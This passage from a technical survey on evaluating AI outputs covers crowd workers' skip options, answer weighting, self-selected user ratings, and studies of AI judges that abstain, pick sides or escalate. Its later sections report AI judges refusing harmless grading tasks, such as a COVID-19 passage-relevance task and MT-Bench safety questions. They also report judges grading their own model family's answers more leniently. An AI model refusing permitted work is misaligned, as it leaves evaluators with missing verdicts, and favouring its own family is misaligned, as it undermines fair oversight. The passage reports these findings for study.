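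The experiment added the skip button and changed the payment at the same time. No group of workers had a skip button under ordinary pay, so the results can't show how much of the improvement came from the bonus. Shah and Zhou call the experiments preliminary. They did not expect workers to understand the payment fully after such a short exposure, and they did not expect moderate changes in the amounts to affect the results much. Plain instructions to mark "I'm not sure" when in doubt may have caused some of the improvement. But many of Großer and Seebauer's uninformed students voted even when they could abstain, so offering the option is unlikely to make every unsure rater skip.

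### How much skipping should help a panel

Shah and Zhou also simulated panels whose members skip whenever their confidence is below 0.75. An exact calculation for two of their cases shows that the benefit of skipping depends on how skill varies. In one, each worker is equally likely to know the answer or to guess. In the other, accuracy is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. Average accuracy is 0.75 in both, so panels whose members must answer have the same error rate.

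| Panel size | Everyone must answer | Half know and half would guess, with skipping | Even spread of accuracy, with skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.6% wrong | 6.3% wrong | 16.2% wrong |
| 5 | 10.4% | 1.6% | 9.5% |
| 7 | 7.1% | 0.4% | 5.8% |
| 9 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 3.7% |

When the only people who skip are those who would have guessed, the panel fails only if nobody knows the answer and the coin toss goes wrong. When accuracy is spread evenly, many of those who skip would have been right more often than not. Shah and Zhou report that skipping helped consistently in their simulations, but on a panel of three with this spread, a threshold of 0.75 slightly raises the error rate. McMurray's model gives a best threshold of about 0.66 for the same panel. An evaluator with only three graders should therefore be careful about asking them to answer only when they are very sure.

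Workers tend to skip hard questions, so Shah and Zhou suggest sending questions with many skips to an expert or to more workers.

### Weighting workers by how much they answer

An evaluator can also use skips to decide how much weight each worker deserves. Li, Vempaty and colleagues (2016), in *Multi-object Classification via Crowdsourcing with a Reject Option*, study tasks in which workers sort an object into one of several classes by answering yes-or-no questions. Three questions are enough for eight classes. Their example is the transcription of Hindi consonants by people who don't speak Hindi. Italian doesn't use aspiration, the puff of breath that separates some Hindi consonants from others, so an Italian speaker might skip the question about aspiration but answer the one about whether the consonant is voiced.

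A worker who answers n questions gets the weight

w = μ^(−n),

where μ is the average accuracy of the answers workers choose to give. If μ is 0.8, workers who answer one, two or three questions get weights of 1.25, 1.56 and 1.95. A worker supports the right class only if all n answers are right, which happens with probability μ^n on average. The weight offsets this, so that each worker is expected to give the right class the same support. Li and colleagues also argue that workers who answer more questions are likely to be more skilled.

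The evaluator can estimate μ from check questions or, more cheaply, by measuring how often workers agree with the majority. In one simulation with three real questions, using ten check questions worked only slightly better than measuring agreement.

In their simulations, the weighted rule did much better than an ordinary majority vote among workers who had to guess when they didn't know. But this comparison combines the effects of letting workers skip and weighting their answers. Their formula for large crowds can separate the two. Suppose 20 workers are each given three questions, skip half the time, and are right 80 percent of the time when they answer.

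| Rule | Probability that all three questions come out right |
|---|---|
| Workers guess instead of skipping, equal weights | 78% |
| Workers skip, weights of μ^(−n) | 94.3% |
| Workers skip, equal weights | 94.7% |

All of the improvement comes from skipping, and the weights make the result slightly worse. In this example, the number of questions that workers answer is unrelated to their accuracy, so the log-odds weights would be equal. The rule could help with real workers if those who answer more are more accurate, but an evaluator should test whether they are before relying on it.

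Li and colleagues also find that, with enough questions, accuracy can rise when workers skip more. This gain disappears if all answers have equal weight, because having fewer answers of the same quality then always lowers accuracy.

### Workers who answer everything

A rule that rewards answering is vulnerable to workers who answer every question at random to earn more. Li and colleagues call them greedy workers. The rule gives their answers the highest weight available, although random answers deserve none. If μ is 0.75 and there are three questions, a greedy worker's weight is 2.37, compared with 1.33 for an honest worker who answers only one.

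Li and colleagues compare two ways of handling the problem. One ignores it and keeps the original weights. The other discards everyone who answered every question, including honest workers who knew all the answers. The share of honest workers discarded depends on how often they skip. If they skip each of three questions half the time, the second method discards one in eight of them. If they skip each question only a fifth of the time, it discards about half.

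Whether to keep or discard complete sets of answers therefore depends on how common greedy workers are. The evaluator can estimate this by comparing the number of complete sets with the number that honest workers would produce at their usual skipping rate. In a simulation with 15 workers and three questions, the method switched from keeping to discarding complete sets when the estimated share of greedy workers passed about 34 percent. In one test, the estimate averaged 26 percent when the true share was 20 percent.

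These results come entirely from simulations, in which greedy workers always guess and honest ones never do. Real workers may guess on some questions and skip others to avoid looking greedy. Double-or-nothing payments discourage guessing in the first place by making it unprofitable, but they require check questions.

### Whether reported confidence helps

An evaluator could let workers skip a question or answer it and report their confidence. In the third version of Shah and Zhou's bridge task, a high-confidence answer multiplied the bonus by 1.5 if it was right and by 0 if it was wrong. For a lower-confidence answer, the factors were 1.4 and 0.5. Under these rules, workers do best to skip when their confidence is below about 0.56, report lower confidence between there and about 0.83, and report high confidence above that. Across the experiments, answers that workers gave with higher confidence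 were more often right.

A 2017 follow-up by Qunwei Li and Pramod Varshney nevertheless concluded that collecting confidence levels did not improve classification, and recommended a plain skip option. That conclusion can't hold for every way of combining answers. If workers report their confidence accurately, an answer with a 95 percent chance of being right should get about seven times the log-odds weight of one with a 60 percent chance, and a rule that weights them equally wastes information. A plain skip option has a practical advantage, though, because people may find it hard to put a number on their confidence. Shah and Zhou use a few broad levels for this reason.

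### Volunteers who choose what to rate

Chatbot users who click thumbs-up or thumbs-down are neither paid nor asked to judge a particular output. Most replies get no rating, and those that do may differ systematically from the rest.

Few studies appear to have measured this self-selection directly in ratings of AI outputs. Research on product reviews gives clearer evidence. Nan Hu, Jie Zhang and Paul Pavlou argued in 2009 that ratings on Amazon typically form a J shape, with many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between. When they asked everyone in a group to rate the same product, the ratings had a single peak. They explained the J shape by suggesting that people mostly buy products they expect to like, and that buyers with moderate opinions seldom write reviews.

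Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and 80 percent are satisfied. The share of positive ratings depends on how often satisfied and dissatisfied users submit ratings.

| Satisfied users who rate | Dissatisfied users who rate | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Positive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 160 | 40 | 80% |
| 2% | 4% | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 2% | 8% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 4% | 2% | 320 | 40 | 89% |

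In general, the odds that a rating is positive equal the true odds that a user is satisfied, divided by how many times as likely dissatisfied users are to rate as satisfied users. Here the true odds are four to one, so the positive share falls to one half when dissatisfied users are four times as likely to rate. Increasing the number of users from ten thousand to ten million would make the estimate more precise but would not reduce this bias.

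Self-selection can also push an average up. Suppose 10 percent of users would give one star, 10 percent two, 20 percent three, 30 percent four and 30 percent five, for an average of 3.6. If those who would give one or five stars are five times as likely to rate as the others, the average rises to about 3.8 and the ratings form a J shape, with 19 percent at one star and 58 percent at five.

Comparisons between models are safer if the same bias affects both. Suppose dissatisfied users are four times as likely to rate as satisfied users for both models. A model that satisfies 90 percent of users then gets 69 percent positive ratings, and one that satisfies 80 percent gets 50 percent, so the better model still ranks higher. But if the second model's failures are harder to notice, its dissatisfied users may be only one and a half times as likely to rate. It then gets 73 percent positive ratings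 and ranks above the better model.

Public comparison sites have a similar weakness. Visitors typically enter a prompt, see replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, so they choose both the tasks and which comparisons get a verdict. Suppose model A is obviously better in 100 of 1,000 comparisons, model B is subtly better in 300, and the two are equally good in the rest. If visitors vote on half of the obvious cases, a tenth of the subtle ones and none of the even ones, A gets 50 votes and B gets 30, so A wins 62.5 percent of the votes even though B was better three times as often.

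User ratings have a further problem when they are used to judge safety. A user who asks for dangerous help and gets it may well be satisfied, and so have little reason to report the harm, despite being the person best placed to do so.

An evaluator can reduce self-selection by choosing at random which users to ask and recording how many decline. If 200 randomly chosen users all answer, the estimate will usually be within about 6 percentage points of the true satisfaction rate, which is closer than in any of the table's examples where the two groups submit ratings at different rates. If some decline, the evaluator knows how many verdicts are missing and can calculate how much those verdicts could change the result.

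## Experiments with AI judges that may abstain

Training may give AI judges an incentive to guess, like the one crowd workers have when they are paid by the answer. Adam Kalai and colleagues argued in 2025 that the usual tests of language models score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, so a model scores higher by guessing than by abstaining. An AI judge trained to do well on such tests may keep guessing even when its instructions allow it to abstain.

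### Fact-checking judges that pick a side

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave AI judges a claim with a fixed set of evidence and offered four verdicts: "supported", "refuted", "conflicting" and "not enough evidence". The last two leave the claim undecided, which is close to abstention but not quite the same, because a judge that answers "conflicting" has still assessed the evidence.

The 285 claims come from AVeriTeC, a public collection of real-world claims that human annotators labeled with the same four verdicts. They labeled 150 of the 285 as conflicting and 35 as lacking evidence. The other 100 were clear, with 50 supported and 50 refuted. The judges received the evidence the annotators had collected, so a one-sided verdict cannot be due to a failed search.

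One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The annotators labeled the claim "conflicting", but a panel of three AI judges answered "refuted", with an average confidence of 0.96.

Xu's prompt strongly encourages judges to use the "conflicting" label. It lists four situations that call for the label, forbids judges to label a mixed case "refuted", and gives three worked examples, all labeled "conflicting". Even so, the panel (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) picked a side on 28 of the 150 conflicting claims, or 19 percent. Xu also tested four newer models as individual judges, and repeated the test with a neutral prompt that only named and briefly explained the four labels.

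| Judge | Picked a side on conflicting claims | Same, with the neutral prompt | Picked a side when evidence was lacking | Right on clear claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 9% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 20% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 29% | 79% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 20% | 68% |

With the neutral prompt, every judge picked a side on most of the conflicting claims. Offering an undecided option is therefore much less effective at getting judges to abstain than explaining when to use it.

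A judge with a low rate of one-sided verdicts can still be inaccurate. Mistral Small 4 had the lowest rate on conflicting claims, but it also answered "conflicting" on 18 percent of the clear ones and got the fewest of those right. Xu reports fewer of these false alarms under the neutral prompt in one passage and fewer under the detailed prompt in another. The first is more plausible, because a prompt containing arguments for a label should lead judges to use that label more often.

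### Majority votes and lone dissenters

All three judges voted on 27 of the panel's 28 one-sided verdicts, and they were unanimous on 14 of those. On the other 13, two judges picked the same side and outvoted a third that had left the claim undecided, so majority voting hid the warning given by the third judge's doubt in nearly half of the 27 cases.

The table compares the panel's majority verdict with two alternatives. The first is an earlier version in which the judges could answer "not enough evidence" but not "conflicting". The second is a single-flag rule, under which one "conflicting" vote stops the panel from picking a side.

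| Arrangement | Picked a side (285 claims) | Share of those verdicts that were right | One-sided verdicts (150 conflicting claims) | Right verdicts (100 clear claims) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, no "conflicting" option | 241 | 39% | 133 | 95 |
| Majority, all four options | 113 | 69% | 28 | 78 |
| Single flag for "conflicting" | 87 | 77% | 15 | 67 |

The single-flag rule removes 13 one-sided verdicts but also removes 11 correct ones. Which rule is better depends on how much worse it is to pick a side wrongly than to leave a clear claim undecided.

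Xu's majority rule counts "conflicting" as a vote. If an evaluator treated it as an abstention and took a majority of the remaining votes, more verdicts would be one-sided. For example, a claim with two votes for "conflicting" and one for "refuted" would come out as refuted.

### Recognizing a conflict without reporting it

The judges may have missed the conflict, or they may have noticed it and picked a side anyway. To find out which, Xu showed each of the four newer judges the same claims and evidence in a fresh conversation, without its earlier verdict or the list of labels. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation, and the judge had to quote a passage for each.

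Before running the test, Xu set conditions for trusting a judge's answers. The judge had to recognize a conflict in at least 70 percent of the cases where it had earlier answered "conflicting". It also had to report conflict on fewer than half of the clear claims it had judged correctly, and significantly less often on those claims than on its one-sided verdicts. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 met these conditions. The other two judges recognized too few of the conflicts they had reported earlier, so the test was inconclusive for them.

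Terra recognized the conflict in 29 of the 44 cases where it had picked a side, and Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On clear claims they had judged correctly, they reported a conflict only 8 and 12 percent of the time, respectively. So in most of their one-sided verdicts, the two judges could find the opposing evidence when a question directed them to it. This doesn't prove that they considered it when they gave the original verdict.

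Xu also had the judges list the evidence for and against each claim before giving a verdict. Terra still picked a side on 27 conflicting claims, and on 18 of them its own list contained opposing evidence. Listing the evidence first reduced Terra's one-sided verdicts by 17 but added 11 false "conflicting" verdicts on clear claims. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate of one-sided verdicts fell from 48 to 39 percent with no increase in false "conflicting" verdicts. Mistral Small 4 did not improve.

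### How far the labels can be trusted

All these rates assume that the annotators' "conflicting" labels are right. Xu planned an independent check but completed only a trial round, in which two reviewers applied the same written rubric to 20 claims. One reviewer marked three claims as conflicting, and the other marked two different claims. In a separate pass, one annotator judged that 9 of the 20 claims were too vague to be definitely true or false, often because they gave no date or used an undefined word such as "unfair".

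Twenty claims are too few to estimate how many labels are wrong. But if people cannot agree on which evidence conflicts, some of the judges' "one-sided" verdicts may be defensible. The comparisons between prompts and voting rules are more reliable than the absolute rates, because they use the same claims and labels.

A judge's verdicts also depend on the hosting service, so small differences between judges mean little. When Xu ran gpt-oss-120b through two services with the same prompt and claims, its verdicts matched on only 217 of 279 claims. It picked a side on 48 percent of the conflicting claims through one service and 39 percent through the other.

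### Physicians and AI judges on the same answers

In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) had five AI models answer 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards for German medical students. Ten physicians and nine AI judges, who could all see a reference answer, then marked the answers as correct or incorrect, or abstained. They were instructed to abstain only if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer confidently.

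The physicians also rated each question's difficulty, and the table shows how often they and five of the AI judges abstained at each level. The last column gives agreement with the physicians' majority on 200 questions that all ten physicians rated. For physicians, this is the average agreement of one physician with the other nine.

| Grader | Easiest questions | Fairly easy | Fairly hard | Hardest | Agreement with physicians |
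|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians (median) | 2.7% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 13.7% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 84.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 82.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 4.9% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 3.6% | 78.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.3% | 7.6% | 7.0% | 7.5% | 69.2% |

Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the physicians almost as often as they agreed with one another. It never abstained in 19,000 judgments, though it disagreed with the physicians' majority on about one answer in eight. Seven of the nine AI judges abstained on at most 0.51 percent of answers. The other two, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3-4B, abstained most often and agreed least with the physicians, but their abstentions had little to do with difficulty.

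The physicians' pattern looks more sensible, but the study exaggerates it somewhat because the same physicians who abstained also rated the difficulty, and someone who cannot judge an answer is likely to call the question hard. Physicians also varied widely in how often they abstained. On the hardest questions, a quarter of them abstained on more than 41 percent of answers, and another quarter on less than 7.5 percent.

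Philipp and colleagues did not test whether either group abstained on answers it would have misjudged. A judge with broad medical knowledge and a reference answer may also rarely lack expertise as the instructions mean it. But the study shows that an evaluator who relies on the best AI judges to flag their own doubtful verdicts will get almost no flags.

### Rubric judges and "not applicable"

AI judges often grade an output against a rubric, a list of separate criteria, some of which may not apply. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three AI judges and the decision model Jev could answer "cannot assess" on yes-or-no criteria and "cannot assess / not applicable" on rating scales. Jev gave a verdict in only eight cases on a criterion about recovering from errors. Abstaining may be the right response on that criterion, since a chatbot that made no errors had nothing to recover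 from.

An evaluator should therefore keep "not applicable" and "cannot assess" as separate options. A better judge might help when the first judge answers "cannot assess", but would not change "not applicable", which is a finding about the output.

The accuracy figures leave out abstentions, so a judge could raise its score by skipping hard criteria. The study limits this problem by comparing two judges only on cases that both scored.

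### Selective judging

If judges seldom choose to abstain, the evaluator can decide when they should. In selective judging, the judge gives a confidence score with every verdict, and the evaluator accepts the verdict only if the score reaches a threshold. Otherwise, the evaluator escalates the output to a stronger judge or a person. Coverage is the share of outputs with an accepted verdict.

Jaehun Jung, Faeze Brahman and Yejin Choi added a statistical guarantee in *Trust or Escalate* (2025). Suppose an evaluator wants at least 90 percent of accepted verdicts to match human labels, and tolerates at most a 5 percent chance of choosing a threshold that misses this target. The evaluator has 500 labeled outputs and starts with a strict threshold.

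At a threshold of 0.9, say, the evaluator would accept 200 verdicts, of which 10 are wrong. If the true error rate were 10 percent, so few errors would occur less than 1 percent of the time, so the threshold passes. Lowering it to 0.8 adds another 100 verdicts, and 24 of the 300 are wrong. The observed error rate is 8 percent, but a judge with a true error rate of 10 percent would do this well about one time in seven. The threshold of 0.8 therefore fails, and the evaluator keeps 0.9, with a coverage of 40 percent. Stopping at the first failure keeps the overall risk at 5 percent, even though the evaluator tries several thresholds.

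Strict guarantees need many labels. Even if the judge makes no mistakes on the labeled outputs, the evaluator needs at least 29 accepted verdicts to guarantee 90 percent accuracy, and 299 to guarantee 99 percent.

The guarantee also holds only on average, across accepted verdicts on outputs similar to the labeled ones. If 5 percent of the accepted outputs are harmful, a judge could call all the harmful ones safe and still meet the 90 percent target. A safety evaluator should therefore test the threshold separately on harmful outputs.

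Jung and colleagues estimate confidence by having a judge imitate several human annotators and measuring how much the imitations agree. They applied the method to human preferences between chatbot replies, on a set where GPT-4 alone almost never reached 80 percent agreement with people. A chain of judges that began with much cheaper models guaranteed more than 80 percent agreement while giving verdicts on almost 80 percent of the comparisons.

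Xu tried a simpler threshold, which carries no guarantee, on the three-judge panel. The panel could pick a side only if its members' average confidence was at least 0.90. This reduced the share of claims on which the panel picked a side from 40 to 29 percent and raised the accuracy of those verdicts from 69 to 79 percent. The threshold blocked 31 verdicts, of which 18 were wrong and 13 were right.

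Confidence did little to separate correct verdicts from wrong ones because the judges were nearly as confident in their one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims (0.90 on average) as in their correct verdicts (0.93). The accepted verdicts were 79 percent accurate, but with 17 errors among 82 verdicts, the evaluator could guarantee only about 70 percent accuracy with the usual 5 percent risk of being wrong.

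Xu then added a check in which another AI judge splits the claim into parts and blocks the verdict if the evidence on any part is mixed. With both checks at the same threshold, accuracy rose to 85 percent and coverage fell to 23 percent. A stricter confidence threshold would also have lowered coverage, so this doesn't show that the extra check was worthwhile. When Xu compared the two methods at equal coverage, the combination did better at one setting and worse at another.

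### Escalating to another AI judge

Escalation helps only if the next judge is right where the one before it was wrong. Suppose a cheap judge handles the outputs it is confident about and passes the rest to an expensive judge. Compared with using the expensive judge for everything, accuracy changes by

P(kept, cheap judge right, expensive judge wrong) − P(kept, cheap judge wrong, expensive judge right),

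where "kept" means that the cheap judge's verdict stands. If both judges make the same mistakes, both terms are small. Escalation then saves money but can barely improve accuracy.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* largely found this with Jev as the cheap judge. On nine test sets, Gemini 3.8 Flash cost 325 times as much as Jev. Jev's confidence was somewhat informative on most sets, because its wrong verdicts tended to have lower scores. But the more expensive judges repeated nearly all of Jev's confident errors, about twice as often as if their errors were independent.

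Escalation from Jev, with thresholds chosen on separate data, did worse than the best single judge on six of the nine sets. The largest gain was 1.5 percentage points, on health advice from chatbots. Choosing thresholds with hindsight and changing how the expensive judges worked raised the largest gain to only 2.7 points. But on seven sets, escalation matched the best of the expensive judges at less than half that judge's cost.

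A person who reviews an escalated case may make different errors than AI judges do, but may also abstain. In the clinical study, physicians abstained most often on the hardest questions.

### Measuring shared errors

If judges repeat one another's mistakes, an evaluator may lose little by dropping some of them from a panel. Kohli's estimate of 2.18 effective votes for nine judges starts from a list of each judge's right and wrong answers. For each of the 36 pairs of judges, he calculated the correlation

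φ = (b − e₁e₂) / √(e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)),

where e₁ and e₂ are the two judges' error rates and b is the share of items that both get wrong. If each judge is wrong 30 percent of the time and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9 percent of items and φ is 0. If both are wrong on 17 percent, φ is 0.38, close to the average of 0.391 that Kohli measured. The formula for effective votes then uses this average.

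Some items are harder than others, which could make judges' errors correlate even if the judges did not share weaknesses. Kohli checked this by shuffling each judge's errors among items on which human annotators disagreed to a similar extent. The average correlation fell to 0.06, so difficulty for humans explains little of it. Some "errors" may still be reasonable answers, because the items were ambiguous sentences and the study counted whatever most annotators chose as correct. On items where at least 80 percent of annotators agreed, the panel had 2.67 effective votes, still far below nine.

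The results were similar on other tasks. The table gives results for three sets of questions about how sentences are related, followed by RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two replies.

| Test set | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

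The comparison favors the single judge because Kohli used the correct answers to pick the best one. An evaluator without labels would have to guess which judge is best, and a majority vote protects against a bad guess.

Choosing judges from different companies helped little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between models from the same company and 0.39 between models from different ones, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy on MNLI to 69.2 percent. By comparison, Kohli estimates that ten human annotators would supply four to six effective votes on the three sentence tasks.

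### Dropping judges from a panel

Removing a judge amounts to making it abstain on every output. Kohli removed each of the nine judges in turn on MNLI, and six of the removals raised the majority's accuracy. Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro raised it most, by 1.3 percentage points. This fits the theory of unequal graders, in which equal votes give weak or redundant judges too much influence.

Philipp and colleagues found little benefit from using a panel. The best combination of judges they found on the 200 shared questions was a panel of five. Its chance-corrected agreement with the physicians was 0.695, compared with 0.694 for Gemini 3 Flash alone, even though they chose the panel after seeing the results, which favored it.

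Their study also gives a reason to exclude judges from grading some answers. Four of the five models that graded their own answers were 8 to 16 percentage points more lenient than judges from other model families grading the same answers. In five of six comparisons, judges were also more lenient toward another model from their own family. Recusing judges from their own family's answers would remove this bias, but different panels would then grade different models.

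In *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, Li (2026) argues against dropping weak judges when the evaluator wants reliable probabilities as well as verdicts. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, verdicts given an 80 percent probability of being right are right 80 percent of the time.

Li used four public test sets in which judges choose the better of two replies, with panels of 38 to 174 judges. Li used half the pairs to estimate each judge's accuracy and set its log-odds weight, then fitted a curve to the same half to correct the panel's overconfidence, and tested the result on the other half. Missing verdicts added nothing to either side.

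Before the correction, pruning worked well. On the test set JudgeBench, keeping only the three most accurate of 38 judges raised accuracy from 73.9 to 80.3 percent. After the correction, Li compared the panels by log loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the panel gave to the right answer. Lower is better. The full panel had a lower loss than the best five judges on all four test sets, with 0.016 against 0.019 on JudgeBench. It also had a lower loss than the panels of three and ten, except on the test set LLMBar, where a panel of ten did about as well as all 53 judges.

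These losses are suspiciously low. A panel that picks the wrong reply has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so its loss on that pair is at least ln 2, or 0.69. An average loss of 0.016 therefore means that at most 2.3 percent of verdicts are wrong. The same panel was wrong 26 percent of the time before the correction, and a curve that only adjusts one overall score should not be able to fix nine in ten of those errors. It could appear to if, for example, the correct reply had the same label in nearly every pair, because the curve could then fit the label instead of the judges' reliability. Until someone explains or reproduces the result, it is weak evidence for keeping every judge.

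### When a weak judge is worth keeping

The theoretical case for keeping weak judges is stronger. An evaluator who knows how the judges' verdicts relate to the truth can ignore a useless judge, so adding a judge cannot worsen the best possible probability estimate, even if the judges' errors are correlated. But an evaluator who must learn that relationship from a few labels may get it wrong.

The advice to prune judges and the advice to keep them all partly serve different goals. Suppose a strong judge is right 85 percent of the time and a weak one 60 percent, with independent errors and both answers equally likely beforehand. The evaluator should follow the strong judge whenever they disagree, so the weak judge never changes a verdict and accuracy stays at 85 percent. But the evaluator can still use the weak judge to identify safer verdicts, because the strong judge is right 89 percent of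 the time when the two agree and 79 percent when they disagree. The evaluator could accept the 57 percent of verdicts on which they agree and escalate the rest.

Dropping weak or redundant judges can therefore help when the panel uses a simple majority and there is no labeled data, provided the evaluator can tell which judges those are. With enough labels to weight the judges, even a weak judge can help decide which verdicts to escalate. But the gain from weighting may be small. When Kohli weighted each judge by its measured accuracy, the panel gained at most 0.2 percentage points on any of the four sets.

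Li's method skips missing verdicts, so it loses any evidence they might provide. An evaluator could instead treat a missing verdict as a third kind of answer and weight it. Li also advises filtering out judges whose answers are unreadable more than 10 percent of the time.

### Forced and optional verdicts from the same judges

The most direct comparison among these studies is between Xu's panel with and without the "conflicting" option. Adding the option reduced one-sided verdicts on the 150 conflicting claims from 133 to 28, but also reduced correct verdicts on the 100 clear claims from 95 to 78. The panel labeled 17 of the clear claims "conflicting".

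Xu deliberately chose a sample with many conflicting claims. The AVeriTeC development set, from which Xu drew all the clear claims, has 38 conflicting claims and 427 clear ones. At the rates found in Xu's sample, the option to abstain would prevent about 27 one-sided verdicts on that set and lose about 73 correct ones. It would be worth having only if a one-sided verdict were at least 2.7 times as harmful as leaving a clear claim undecided.

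This is not a clean comparison of forced and optional verdicts, because the judges could answer "not enough evidence" in both versions, and the version with the extra option also had the detailed instructions. Since the newer judges picked a side on about 60 percent of conflicting claims under the neutral prompt, the instructions may account for much of the improvement.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested the model Jev with one rating format that allowed "not applicable" and another that required a rating. The format that required a rating was significantly more accurate on four of seven test sets and never significantly less accurate. With Perplexity's Decider, a similar model, that format was more accurate on two sets and less accurate on two. The formats also differed in how they turned probabilities into a rating, so the option to abstain may not have contributed to the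 differences in accuracy.

None of the five studies compares the same panel's verdicts on the same outputs with and without a "cannot assess" option, keeping the instructions otherwise identical. Such an experiment would need known answers and a fixed rule for combining verdicts, and should report coverage as well as accuracy. It could also vary what the judges know about the consequences of a verdict, since neither Xu's prompt nor the clinical one mentions those consequences.

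For many current judges, the effect of allowing abstention on accuracy would probably be close to zero. If a judge abstains on 0.51 percent of answers and the option doesn't affect its other verdicts, making it answer everything can change its accuracy by at most 0.51 percentage points. The effect can be substantial only if the instructions lead judges to abstain more often, or if the evaluator imposes abstention through a confidence threshold.

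## Missing verdicts in real evaluations

AI judges that almost never choose to abstain can still leave many outputs without a verdict, because they refuse to judge the content or return an answer the software cannot read. Evaluators' counts of these failures range from a handful to about 42 percent of the requests sent to one judge on one task.

### How many verdicts go missing

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) tested whether 25 AI judges give the same verdict when an evaluator rewords the instructions. In one task, the judge gets a search query about COVID-19 and two passages, and picks the more relevant one. Each of the 250 items appears in both passage orders and under two wordings, so each judge receives 1,000 requests.

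Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused about a quarter of these requests and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1 percent, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other 22 judges refused none. The medical topic probably triggered the refusals, since choosing the more relevant passage is a harmless task.

Sonnet returned 583 usable verdicts, 249 refusals and 168 unreadable answers. Counting refusals as unreadable answers would put its format error rate at 41.7 percent, but the rate was 22.4 percent among the 751 requests it did not refuse. An evaluator who saw only the combined figure might rewrite the format instructions, which would not reduce the refusals. Providers also mark refusals differently in the data they return, so software that recognizes only one provider's marker will record no refusals for the others.

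Refusals can go unnoticed for a long time. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, evaluated a small Brazilian Portuguese model with a Portuguese version of MT-Bench, a test in which an AI judge scores answers from 1 to 10. The judge, a Claude model, refused to score two of the six safety questions for every model, whatever the answer said. The provider's service returns a refusal as a normal response, not an error, so the software averaged the other four scores. When the researchers searched their older results, they found the same gap in all eight files from this test. Their tables now show the number of scores in each average and the judge's refusals for each model.

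Other evaluations lose very few verdicts. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) studied the judge in Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares two models' answers to difficult coding and mathematics prompts. The judge, GPT-4.1, gave a readable verdict on 16,996 of 17,000 requests. It compares each pair of answers twice, once in each order. Yorke dropped a prompt from a comparison if either verdict was missing in any of the runs involved, which left 496 or 497 of the 500 prompts. In an earlier experiment, unreadable answers from a Gemini judge eliminated 15 prompts.

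### Missing at random and not at random

The damage depends on which verdicts are missing as well as how many. Statisticians classify missing data using a scheme Donald Rubin introduced in 1976. Verdicts are missing completely at random if every output is equally likely to be missing its verdict, as when a server fails at random. They are missing at random if the chance of a missing verdict depends only on things the evaluator has recorded, such as the topic. They are missing not at random if, even among outputs with the same records, that chance still depends on the verdict the judge would have given.

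Suppose an evaluator tests 500 medical outputs and 500 outputs on other topics. 50 medical outputs and 10 others are harmful, so the true rate of harmful outputs is 6 percent. The judge refuses to grade 200 of the medical outputs and grades everything else correctly.

| Medical outputs the judge refuses | Harmful outputs among the 300 graded medical ones | Rate among all graded outputs | Rate after weighting by topic |
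|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful, 180 safe | 30 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| 30 harmful, 170 safe | 20 | 3.8% | 4.3% |

To weight by topic, the evaluator estimates the rate for each topic and averages the two rates, weighting each by its topic's share of all outputs, graded or not. This gives the right answer in the first row, where the judge refuses 40 percent of both harmful and safe medical outputs. It gives the wrong answer in the second row, where the judge refuses 60 percent of the harmful ones and 38 percent of the safe ones. The evaluator cannot tell from the graded outputs which row applies, because the verdicts needed to decide are missing.

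Refusals to grade sensitive content are likely to resemble the second row. A judge reads the tested model's reply as well as the prompt, so it is probably more likely to refuse when the reply gives working instructions for a weapon than when the reply declines to help. If the judge refuses to grade a larger share of harmful replies than of harmless ones, the flag rate among the graded replies is too low.

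Sonnet's refusals in the COVID-19 task clearly depended on the content. Bellibatlu and colleagues compared its verdicts under two wordings for 500 combinations of item and passage order, and 130 of these pairs of verdicts had no usable comparison. If these are the pairs with at least one refusal, then Sonnet must have refused both wordings in 119 and only one in 11. If Sonnet had refused at random at the same overall rate, it would have refused both wordings in only about 31 pairs. Bellibatlu and colleagues conclude that the verdicts are not missing at random. The pattern shows that Sonnet was more likely to refuse some items than others, but not how it would have judged the items it refused.

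In the Portuguese evaluation, the refusals depended on the question, not the answer. The evaluator still can't correct for them, because weighting requires the judge to have graded at least some outputs of each kind, and the judge scored no answers to those two questions.

Yorke checked whether the 15 prompts lost to unreadable Gemini answers were unusual. They did not differ from the others in formatting or the relative length of the two answers, and they included both subjects and all three outcomes under the usual judge. The loss was therefore plausibly random, but the lost prompts could still differ in ways Yorke did not measure.

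### Worst-case bounds

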